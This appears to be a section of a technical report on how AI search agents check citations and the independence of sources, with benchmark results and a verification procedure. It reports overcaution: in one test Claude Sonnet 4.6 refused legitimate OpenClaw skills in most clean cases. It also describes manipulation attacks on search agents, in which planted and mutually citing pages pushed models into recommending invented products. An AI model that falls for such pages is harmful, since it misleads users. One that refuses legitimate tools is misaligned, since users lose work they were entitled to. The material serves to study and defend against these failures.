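This test was easy because nobody had edited or disguised the machine text. The researchers then tested the detectors on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. Pangram missed 31.4% and GPTZero 30.4%. The two disagreed about 19 articles, and the counts imply that both missed 23 (22%), so running two detectors helps only somewhat. Some of the missed articles may have been written by people, since the researchers assumed that everything on those sites came from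 a model.

False alarms seem rare. The companies report a rate of about one in 10,000, and finding no errors in 200 human texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Even at 1.5%, fewer than a tenth of the 3,056 cited pages that Pangram flagged would be human-written. If Pangram missed machine-written pages as often across the web as it did on the seven sites, the true machine-written share of citations would be about 23% instead of 16%.

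A detector is most useful when an agent runs it on a sample of a site's articles. If it flags seven of ten and the site claims a staff of reporters, something is wrong. One flagged article may mean only that its author used a model to polish the prose. NewsGuard uses Pangram this way, to find candidates for its analysts to review.

### Why authorship settles little

A page written by a model isn't necessarily wrong. A careful publisher may use a model to draft a summary of its own data and have an editor check it. For now, agents can't rely on disclosure to identify such publishers. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for a statement about AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none.

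Human authorship does not guarantee reliability either. Russian state media, for example, employ journalists. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a real, named European journalist who apologised for publishing quotations that AI had fabricated. EFF cites an Associated Press report on a Wyoming newspaper reporter who filed at least seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people. In both cases, checking the author and the employer would not have exposed the fabricated quotations.

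In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer reading list in which more than half of the books did not exist. Fortune (2025) reported that the list's author, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and not checking the results. Both newspapers have long histories, known owners and real staff, so an agent checking only site-level signals would have found no problem. Looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have revealed the fake books in minutes.

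## Several pages that repeat one unsupported claim

The *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* both distributed the same reading list of invented books, so neither paper confirmed the other. Agreement between sites is good evidence only if they gathered their information separately. Suppose one site in ten would publish a given false claim. Three sites that checked it separately would all publish it about one time in a thousand (0.1³). If two of them copied the third, all three would publish it one time in ten, so the copies add no evidence.

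### How one claim reaches many pages

Most copying is routine and honest. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies were missing from it. The researchers sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause:

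| Cause of the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same news agency story | 52 |
| Papers with one owner sharing articles | 40 |
| Articles licensed from another publisher (syndication) | 22 |
| The same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match, caused by shared text such as login notices | 27 |

Articles shared among newspapers with the same owner were nearly as common as agency copy, so an agent that looked only for news agency credits would miss them.

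Citation chains have the same effect. If a blog cites a magazine that cites a newspaper, a reader sees three pages that agree. One actor can also run several sites that each make the claim in different words, as the operators of the local news networks described above could easily do.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) shows how copying can make a majority vote wrong. Three databases list the employers of five researchers. The first is right about all five, the second about three and the third about two. A majority vote gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. Then two more databases copy the third, one with a change. The majority is now wrong about three researchers, although nobody has added any information.

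Search products make this mistake in practice. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited for the main claim were not independent. Using several agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the system used a majority vote or a judge model.

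### Planted agreement in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what happens when someone deliberately creates agreement between pages. Their benchmark, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI search products will use them. Its 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology all invite a recommendation. A program replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting an invented product or service. The manipulation counted as successful if the answer recommended that product or service, even with a general caveat such as advice to see a doctor.

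Each of the 13 models faced 264 manipulated cases, and no model recommended the planted product when the results were clean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust, with every type of manipulation having a 0.0% success rate against it. The table shows the rates for six of the other models.

| Model | All types | One forged authority | Several seemingly independent pages | Pages citing one another |
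|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The "all types" column understates the problem of false agreement because it includes three manipulations that hid text in a page or put the claim only in the search snippet, and these averaged between 0.3% and 2.4%. Across the three types in the table, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted product in 55% of cases. However, the benchmark guaranteed that the planted pages appeared in the search results, and a real manipulator would first have to get them there.

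A failed manipulation could still change the answer. The researchers scored how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the manipulator's aim, and compared it with the same model's answer to clean results. When pages cited one another, the answer had moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 15.0% of failures. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since the hidden-text manipulations produced such shifts in about 2.5% of failures. Models also overrated the credibility of their own answers. On technology questions where they had recommended the planted product, they rated their answers 0.61 on average, while a separate judge model gave them 0.30.

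The most robust models seem to have been robust for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that some results looked coordinated and used the rest to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question, and the researchers suspect it relied mostly on knowledge from its training.

### Repetition and the number of voices

Chen, Ren and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. With one, two and three distinct pages, the model recommended the product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. Repeating one forged authority two or three times, or moving the planted pages down the list, made almost no difference.

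That doesn't show that copies are harmless, because the repeated pages in this test all came from the same supposed institution. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people and varied how many outlets reported each claim. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
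|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two small models accepted a claim when the same text appeared under three outlets' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less likely to accept identical text, but it accepted every claim that came in three wordings, which a language model can easily produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so removing copies could help it little.

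*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models by showing them documents that opposed their first answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70–77% of cases, compared with 63–68% for distinct documents. When the answer did change, it took about 1.4 distinct documents on average, compared with about 2 paraphrases.

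One experiment found that adding publishers had almost no effect. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, three reports that all relied on one unsupported assertion. The model called the claim verified in 78.3% of cases when the reports came from several publishers and in 75.0% when they all came from one. Both rates were so high that a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

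### One false article at the top

Even a single page can outweigh several that contradict it. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so that no model could know the answers from training. They asked six models 587 factual questions, ten times each, with and without one false article at the top of the first search results. The true articles stayed available, and the models could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

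| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. Four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. One false article gives $8.7 million, cites an unpublished review that no other page mentions, and describes the correct figure as a common mistake. In a representative run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

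The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed, so it couldn't be used to detect the errors. They also didn't search more, even though their instructions told them to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 tool calls with normal results and 6.6 with the false article.

People using the same search tool did far better, answering 98% of questions correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. The human test used only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and each question appeared under both conditions, so some participants may have remembered an answer. Still, the results show that the articles contained enough evidence to answer the questions.

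The two benchmarks test different skills. In SearchGEO, the other results were real, and a model could recommend a familiar product without judging the planted one. In Synthetic Web, the model had no prior knowledge of the subject and had to choose between conflicting pages. This probably explains part of why one false article did more damage in Synthetic Web, but the benchmarks also tested different models. Shah and Ozgur tested models from 2024 and 2025 in an invented web, so their figures are poor estimates of how current agents perform on the real web. SearchGEO's models are newer, but they also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

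The benchmarks also leave the effect of rank unsettled. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models give too much weight to the first result, but they placed the false article only in that position. SearchGEO varied the position of the planted pages for one model and found no significant difference.

### Tracing pages to their origin

Zhao, Hao and colleagues group pages by "evidence root", the original source of a page's support for the claim. An agent can apply this idea in five steps.

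1. **Write down the exact claim.** A newspaper may copy its national news from an agency and report local news itself, so two pages can be independent on one claim and not on another.
2. **Follow each page back.** Look for a credit such as "according to the ministry", open the links, and search for a distinctive phrase or figure to find the earliest page that has it. Stop at whoever did the measuring, interviewing or deciding.
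3. **Compare pages that give no credit.** Shared wording, names, figures and errors all suggest a common origin.
4. **Group the pages by origin.** A page that says "several outlets report" belongs with the outlets it summarises. Two journalists who interviewed witnesses separately count as two origins, but two analyses of one dataset count as one.
5. **Count the groups.** A page whose origin the agent can't find shouldn't add to the count.

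To detect shared wording in step 3, a program can compute the Jaccard coefficient, introduced above for missing pages, over runs of five words. Metales and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.6 as a sign of copying. This threshold linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

A second test catches most of those, because a rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers. The program lists the people, places, dates, figures and quotations in each report and calculates the share of the later report's items that the earlier one lacks:

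novelty = (items only in the later report) / (all items in the later report)

A novelty score below 0.4 marks a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Its detection rate fell to 74% when the researchers told phi4 to add invented details. It caught only 17% of ordinary cases where two outlets had worked from the same source, because journalists add facts of their own. A high novelty score is therefore weak evidence of independence.

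Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying because they gave the same wrong answers. Suppose each site gets a figure wrong 10% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong figures. Two independent sites will give the same wrong figure 0.1% of the time (10 × 0.01²), but a site and its copier will do so 10% of the time, 100 times as often. Two independent sites will give the same correct figure 81% of the time, and a site and its copier 90% of the time, so a shared correct figure is almost no evidence of copying. As *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out, the method fails when the copied source is accurate, because there are few errors to share.

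None of these comparisons can link pages that one actor has written separately. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 62% of the false claims from coordinated sources before the program grouped the reports and 61% afterwards. The agent has to look outside the suspect pages. For an unfamiliar product, it can check a regulator's register or look for a test by an organisation it has already verified. The earlier checks on domains and quoted people also apply, because no one outside a forged institute will have heard of its staff.

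Grouping works well against ordinary copies. When a program passed phi4 only one report from each group, the model accepted 14% of reworded false claims instead of 67%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved as much on the false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points because repetition had been making it accept more of those too.

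A record of the groups is also useful, because an origin may later turn out to be wrong. Boots sent agents corrections of an unsupported source. The agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when the correction also named the reports that relied on that source, and 16 of 63 when it didn't.

### An example with five pages

Suppose a user asks whether a shorter working week reduces sick leave. The agent finds five pages with the claim that a trial at the council of Harnwick, an invented town, cut sick leave by 37%.

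| Page | Date | Credit given |
|---|---|---|
| A. Council's press release | 3 March | None |
| B. News agency story | 3 March | "the council said" |
| C. Regional newspaper | 4 March | None |
| D. Personnel magazine | 9 March | None |
| E. Consultancy's blog | 2 April | "several outlets report", with links to C and D |

Page B, an agency story, credits the council, which leads the agent to page A. Page C, a newspaper article, gives no credit, so the agent compares its text with page B. B has 400 distinct five-word runs and C has 300, and they share 290. Their Jaccard coefficient is 290/(400 + 300 − 290) ≈ 0.71, so C is a copy of B.

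The magazine article (D) is worded differently from the newspaper article (C), but 12 of its 15 names, figures and quotations also appear in C. Its novelty is 3/15 = 0.2, so D is a rewrite of C. The blog summarises both and adds no evidence.

All five pages also say that the trial covered 640 staff, while the council's staffing table lists 460. Somebody probably swapped two digits in the press release. A reporter who got the figures independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the shared error supports treating the five pages as one source.

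The five pages therefore have one origin, the organisation that ran the trial. The agent should look for the absence records or an outside evaluation. A trade union's own survey of the staff would also be a second origin. If the agent finds none of these, it should cite the press release and attribute the figure to the council.

A single origin is sometimes enough. In the benchmark question about the penalty, the four correct articles all restate one section of the law, so they are hardly more independent than the five pages about Harnwick. They deserve more trust because a law is the authority on its own penalties and anyone can read it, whereas the $8.7 million figure rests on a review that nobody else can see. Requiring two origins for every claim would also reject many true ones. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half the true claims had only one source each, and a two-source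 rule blocked all of them.

### Cautionary prompts and excessive suspicion

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested whether a warning protects weaker models. In their prompt, they ranked types of source by reliability, asked for two or three independent sources for each claim, and told the model to treat web content as potentially hostile. The table shows how often the manipulations succeeded.

| Model | All types, no warning | All types, warning | Pages citing one another, no warning | Pages citing one another, warning |
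|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The warning helped all three models overall, but it did not help Gemini 3 Flash against pages that cite one another. Asking for three independent sources may not help a model that mistakes linked pages for independent ones. The software around the model also matters. Under the default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, one forged authority fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 59.1% of cases, up from 27.3%, but fooled the other two models less often.

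A model can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test, the researchers asked for add-on "skills" for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw or the use of its skills, although both were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the search results included three planted pages recommending an invented skill, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill every time and printed the install command.

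A model's score on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar products, since GPT-5.4-mini had been fooled in only 0.8% of the main cases. Claude's rejections may be specific to OpenClaw. It made none in eleven clean tests with other tools or in four OpenClaw tasks that only involved reading information, though it gave no useful answer in three of those four. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't measure whether the cautionary prompt makes other models reject legitimate products.

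Telling a model that its sources share an origin can also make it too strict. Metales and colleagues added a note to three reprints saying that all three were the same wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones when it saw a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one. It is therefore safer for the program to remove duplicates before the model reads anything.

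## Combining the checks in one procedure

If the program removes duplicates before the model reads anything, the model has one fewer decision to make. This division also works well for most of the other checks. The program can fetch pages, compare strings and keep a record the same way every time, leaving the model to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

### The steps and the record

The procedure runs from the first search to the final answer. The agent gathers material in steps 1 to 6, writes the answer in step 7, and checks it in the remaining steps.

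1. Log every address that a search tool returns, with its title, its snippet and the time.
2. Request the page with a static fetch and follow any redirects. Record the requested address, the final address, the time and the status code.
3. Test whether the response is usable, and render the page if the test flags it. Record the fetch outcome and which kind of fetch produced the text.
4. Save the text and record its hash, a short string that a program calculates from the whole text and that changes if any character changes.
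5. Extract the registrable domain from the final address and compare it with known names. If the page appears under a known organisation's name, look up that organisation's official domain. Record both domains and where the official one came from.
6. Have the model copy out the passage it wants to use, then search the saved text for those words. Record the passage and its position, or discard it if the search fails.
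7. Have the model write each sentence from recorded passages and mark it with their record numbers. The program replaces the numbers with addresses.
8. Look for citations that bypassed the record, such as an address that the model typed itself. Put these addresses through steps 2 to 6, with an archive lookup after a 404, and look up bibliographic references in a registry.
9. Give a model the claim, the passage and the text around it, and ask for a verdict on each part of the claim. Record the verdict and which model gave it.
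10. For claims that matter to the user's decision, group the sources by origin and record the number of groups.
11. Repair only the sentences that failed, and repeat steps 8 and 9 for them.
12. Give every citation a verification status, and ask a web archive to save the page.

Four statuses are enough for most purposes:

- *Supported*: the agent read the document, found no sign of a false publisher, and has a passage that supports the claim.
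- *Exists, text unchecked*: a registry or an official site confirms the document, but the agent couldn't read the relevant part.
- *Unchecked*: the agent could confirm neither the document nor its content.
- *Rejected*: the source appears to be invented, its publisher is an impostor, or it doesn't support the claim.

The hash lets anyone confirm later that the saved text is the one the agent read. It also exposes some substitute pages, because two different articles on one site should never have the same hash. If the live page's hash has changed, the agent should search for the passage again. The change is weak evidence of a problem, since a new date in the footer is enough to cause it.

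*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant with a similar log. The program records each action as one line in a text file and only adds lines. It labels the files the agent produces as current, stale or unverified, and flags a citation if the file has changed since the agent wrote it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a list of actions and references isn't enough, because an auditor can't tell from it which source supports which claim. The record numbers in step 7 supply that link.

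### Citing only pages the agent has opened

Step 7 is a form of a simpler rule that the agent may cite only what it has retrieved. The strictest version limits citations to pages the agent has opened. Rao and colleagues suggest that such a limit may explain why OpenAI deep research gave fewer fabricated addresses than Gemini's agent, but they couldn't inspect either system. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) lets its agent open only addresses that a search returned, but also lets it cite search snippets. *Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns from an agent's citations which resources to search, discards any cited document that no tool returned.

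All three versions stop fabricated addresses with very little computation, because the program only compares two lists. The strict version requires far more change from current agents. In the 65 reports that Singha Roy and colleagues collected from GPT-5.6 Luna, it would delete 81% of the citations and leave 45 reports with none. The model would presumably open more pages if it had to. At Zhang's average of 5.8 seconds a page, Claude Sonnet 5 could open the roughly 22 pages it cited per report in about two minutes, or much less if it fetched several at once.

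The rule doesn't check whether the agent understood the page or whether the page was worth opening. A soft 404 counts as opened unless a check like step 3 tests the response. Impostor sites and content farms open normally, and the agent can still cite a page it has read for the wrong claim.

It also does little about overstatement. Singha Roy and colleagues scored how far each report's main conclusions went beyond its cited documents. They then had two models write the reports again, given the full text of those documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that left out an important qualification or overstated the evidence more seriously.

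| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Access to the full text removed about a fifth of the overstated conclusions, and the combination removed more than half. A GPT-5 judge assigned the scores. It matched a human annotator's score on 56% of claims and came within one point on 93%, so small differences mean little. Similarly, the open agent QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, but 55% of its conclusions were overstated.

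Opening pages also helps less if another model writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced mistakes through AI-Q, Nvidia's open research system, in which "researcher" sub-agents pass notes to a main agent. Extracts from single documents were faulty in 3.8% of cases, while 70.8% of sampled sentences in the researchers' notes were faulty. When the main agent received the extracts instead of the notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors on the share of supported claims are about four points, so the gain in precision is the firmer result. Both gains favour giving the model that writes the report passages copied from the source.

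### Checking citations after writing

The alternative is to let the agent write freely and test its citations afterwards. Onweller and colleagues built their framework for this purpose. A parser that uses no model extracts each link and the sentences it belongs to. A tool that can run scripts then fetches the page, and each claim-link pair gets three pass-or-fail scores. The table gives the range of scores across their 14 models.

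| Score | What a citation needs to pass | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | The address returns accessible content | 80.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Relevant content | A model judge finds the page on the claim's topic | 60.6% | 87.9% | 95.7% |
| Fact check | A model judge finds the claim's facts supported by the page | 24.4% | 51.6% | 76.8% |

The researchers calibrated the fact-check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The scores cover only reports that contained valid citations, which makes weak models look better than they are. For example, all of Pixtral Large's links worked, but it produced a cited report for only 17% of the questions.

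This scoring works well for measuring models. An agent filtering its own citations would need more detail, because the link score is zero whether the page is missing, it is behind a paywall, the site blocks bots or the request times out. None of the scores reflects who published the page.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which every quantitative claim must match a verbatim quotation from a saved source, with its location. An automatic test blocks publication until all of them do. Five of the 15 claims in the paper's own first draft failed. One contradicted its source and four went beyond what their sources supported, although the writer had read the papers and had no deadline. This is one small case, but it suggests that even careful writing needs a later check.

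Agents damage reports when they revise them, so the procedure must also control how they fix bad citations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five research agents feedback on their reports. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes but broke 16–28% of the previously satisfactory content. In one test, the feedback only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. The share of cited claims that their sources supported then fell for all four agents whose citations the researchers scored, by 2 to 10 points for OpenAI's and by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's. Better prompts and a dedicated revising agent did not solve the problem. Step 11 therefore limits the repair to the sentences that failed and checks them again.

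### Attaching citations during or after writing

Another choice is when the model adds its citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares models that cite as they write with models that finish a draft and then add or correct citations. It uses four datasets that come with correct citations. Coverage is the share of those correct citations that appear in the response, and correctness combines precision and recall. The table shows results for the two methods that are easiest to compare, which both use plain retrieval and the same model.

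| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, during | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing during writing when precision is critical, as in checking individual claims. Two library experts also rated samples of the output. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. They found citations that were invented or came from outside the collection in 37% and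 41% of responses, respectively.

These results are a weak guide for current agents. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the sources came from fixed collections. The paper also defines coverage and recall in almost the same words but reports very different values for them, such as 78% and 9% on LongBench-Cite, so it's hard to know how much the extra coverage matters.

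These scores also don't capture the risk of post-rationalized citations, which is higher when the model looks for support after writing the claim. The procedure therefore attaches passages during writing and uses the later stage only to test them.

### Ordering the checks by cost and stakes

The cheapest tests should run first and on everything, because each one reduces the work left for the expensive ones.

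| Check | Which citations get it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the log, search for the passage | All | No web request |
| Static fetch, length test, domain comparison | All addresses | About 2 seconds |
| Registry lookup | References, and papers that the agent can't open | A few requests |
| Rendered fetch | Pages that the tests flag | About 20 seconds |
| Model verdict on support | All, or the most important if money is short | About 1 US cent |
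| Second judge, grouping by origin | Claims that matter | Several searches and model calls |

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that verifying a citation costs 1.1 cents, or $110 for 10,000 citations. About a cent of that is for reading the cited article's full text. The paper suggests that publishers with large workloads check only high-priority citations. An individual user has little reason to economise, since checking a report with 22 citations costs about 25 cents.

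*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides good evidence for running rule-based checks before using a model. The paper introduces a benchmark of 2,526 bibliographic references and a rule-based checker that labels each one as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. In one setup, the checker runs first and only the uncertain references go to a model, which may look them up in databases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. When the same model handled every reference and decided whether to use the checker, it also caught 99.0% but wrongly flagged 43.1%.

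If 2% of references are false, about 35% of the staged version's flags would be correct, compared with 4% for the model alone. The researchers attribute the false alarms to models that flag a reference as soon as one database lacks it. They recommend treating a single absence as "uncertain". They developed the checker alongside the benchmark, so they present the staged result as an upper bound.

Li and colleagues use a similar order for references. Their checker tries its own store of confirmed references, then any links in the reference, then scholarly databases, and finally a general web search. It stops at the first stage that confirms the reference. Stopping early is safe only after a confirmation, so a reference that fails one stage has to go through the rest.

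In Onweller and colleagues' results, nearly all links worked, but about half of the citations failed the fact check. An agent that runs only the cheap tests, such as checking that links work, would therefore miss most bad citations. If money is short, it would do better to cite fewer sources and check that each one supports the claim it is cited for.

Independence checks are worth the extra work when a wrong claim would change what the user does, as with a drug dose or a filing deadline, or when the sources disagree. A birth date mentioned in passing doesn't need one.

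### Which model should do the checking

The model that wrote the answer can check it in the same conversation or in a fresh one, or another model can do it. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from tasks other than citation.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing in a fresh conversation was not significantly better than reviewing in the original one (F1 scores of 28.6% and 27.1%). Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the benefit may come partly from that model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside reviewer, did no better than the original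 model.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger bias in six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. The odds of accepting one were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it, even in a fresh conversation that did not identify the source. Solving the problem again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, because the models repeated the error in 79% of cases. The models did better when they checked one visible difference between the answer and an alternative, and based their verdict on what they observed.

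A citation check can hide the claim from the checker by having the program ask only what figure the passage gives, then compare the answer with the claim. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a related method on step-by-step solutions. The model found 59% of the errors when it answered its check questions without seeing the solution, only slightly more than the 55% it found otherwise.

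*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models showed little or no extra reluctance to accept a correction to their own draft when a program had already verified the correction. The writing model can therefore make the repairs in step 11. For the verdicts in step 9, a different and equally capable model is better for important claims, and a fresh conversation with the same model is acceptable for the others.

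### When a check cannot finish

Some sources are unavailable to the agent because the site has a paywall, blocks bots, or excludes crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages they should not visit. The agent should respect these restrictions. *VeriTrace* (2026), a research agent, follows robots.txt rules, avoids paywalled and login-only pages, and uses only short excerpts.

In step 3, an agent can render a page whose text loads by script, but it shouldn't use rendering to get past a refusal by posing as a person's browser or solving a bot check. After a 429, it can wait and try again, but if the refusals continue, it should treat them like any other block.

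Several lawful routes remain:

1. Confirm that the document exists through its DOI record or a library catalogue, which doesn't involve the blocked site at all.
2. Look for an open copy, such as a preprint, the author's manuscript in a university repository, or a version in PubMed Central. Compare its title and authors with the record, and cite the version that the agent read, since a preprint can differ from the published article.
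3. Look for an archive snapshot and test it like any other response.
4. Ask the user, who may have a subscription, to supply the passage.

If none of these works, the agent records the source as unchecked, or as existing with its text unchecked, along with the reason and time so a later run can try again. It shouldn't call the source fabricated. Many addresses stayed undecided in Rao and colleagues' correction experiment, so this status will be common.

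### Four citations

Suppose a user asks whether road salt harms river fish, and the draft answer contains four citations. All the names and addresses are invented.

The first citation supports a claim that salt levels in northern lakes have doubled, and gives the address www.lakes-institute.example/reports/2025/salt-trends. The address isn't in the search log, so the model typed it from memory. The server returns a 404, the archive has no snapshot, and a search of the institute's site finds no such report. The agent rejects it and looks for another source for the claim.

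The second is a council's winter report, cited for the 4,100 tonnes of salt it spread last year. The search log contains the address and a snippet with the figure. The server returns a 200 and 1,210 characters of text, enough to pass the length test, but the figure isn't there, even after rendering. The agent requests a random path in the same folder and gets an almost identical page, so the address is a soft 404. An archive snapshot from March does contain the figure, so the agent cites the snapshot with the status "supported, from an archive copy".

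The third citation is to an article, apparently from the Rivers Agency, stating that salt kills one in five young trout. The page loads in full and supports the claim word for word. Its domain is rivers-agency-data.example, but a government register lists the agency's domain as rivers-agency.example. The official site has neither the article nor a link to the other domain, which is seven weeks old. The agent rejects the citation.

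The fourth source is a journal article cited for a 31% drop in hatching. The publisher's site returns a 403 error. The DOI record matches the title, authors and year and shows no retraction, but the agent finds no open copy. The PubMed abstract reports that salt reduced hatching but gives no figure. The agent therefore gives the 31% claim the status "exists, text unchecked". It could instead cite the abstract, which it has read, for the weaker claim that salt reduced hatching.

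The table compares these results with those of the two simpler methods.

| Citation | Only opened pages allowed | Onweller and colleagues' scores | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated address | Removed | Fails on the link | Rejected |
| Soft 404 | Kept, if any 200 counts as opened | Passes on the link, fails on topic | Supported, from an archive copy |
| Lookalike domain | Kept | Passes all three | Rejected |
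| Paywalled paper | Removed | Fails on the link | Exists, text unchecked |

Both simpler methods treat the genuine paper and the invented address the same way, and both accept the impostor. But the full procedure's result for the impostor depends on the register. If no independent source had listed the Rivers Agency's domain, the agent would have had only a suspicious name and a recent registration date, and it should have marked the impostor "unchecked".

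## Telling the user how far a source was checked

The agent can mark a source "unchecked" in its record, but the reader sees only the answer, so the agent has to state that status there. The wording matters because most readers never open the source.

### How often readers open the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had installed monitoring software, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with links to sources. People clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

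The 1% may be a little low. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and they collected the summaries in April, when some would have differed from the ones people had seen. Many searches are also too trivial to need a check.

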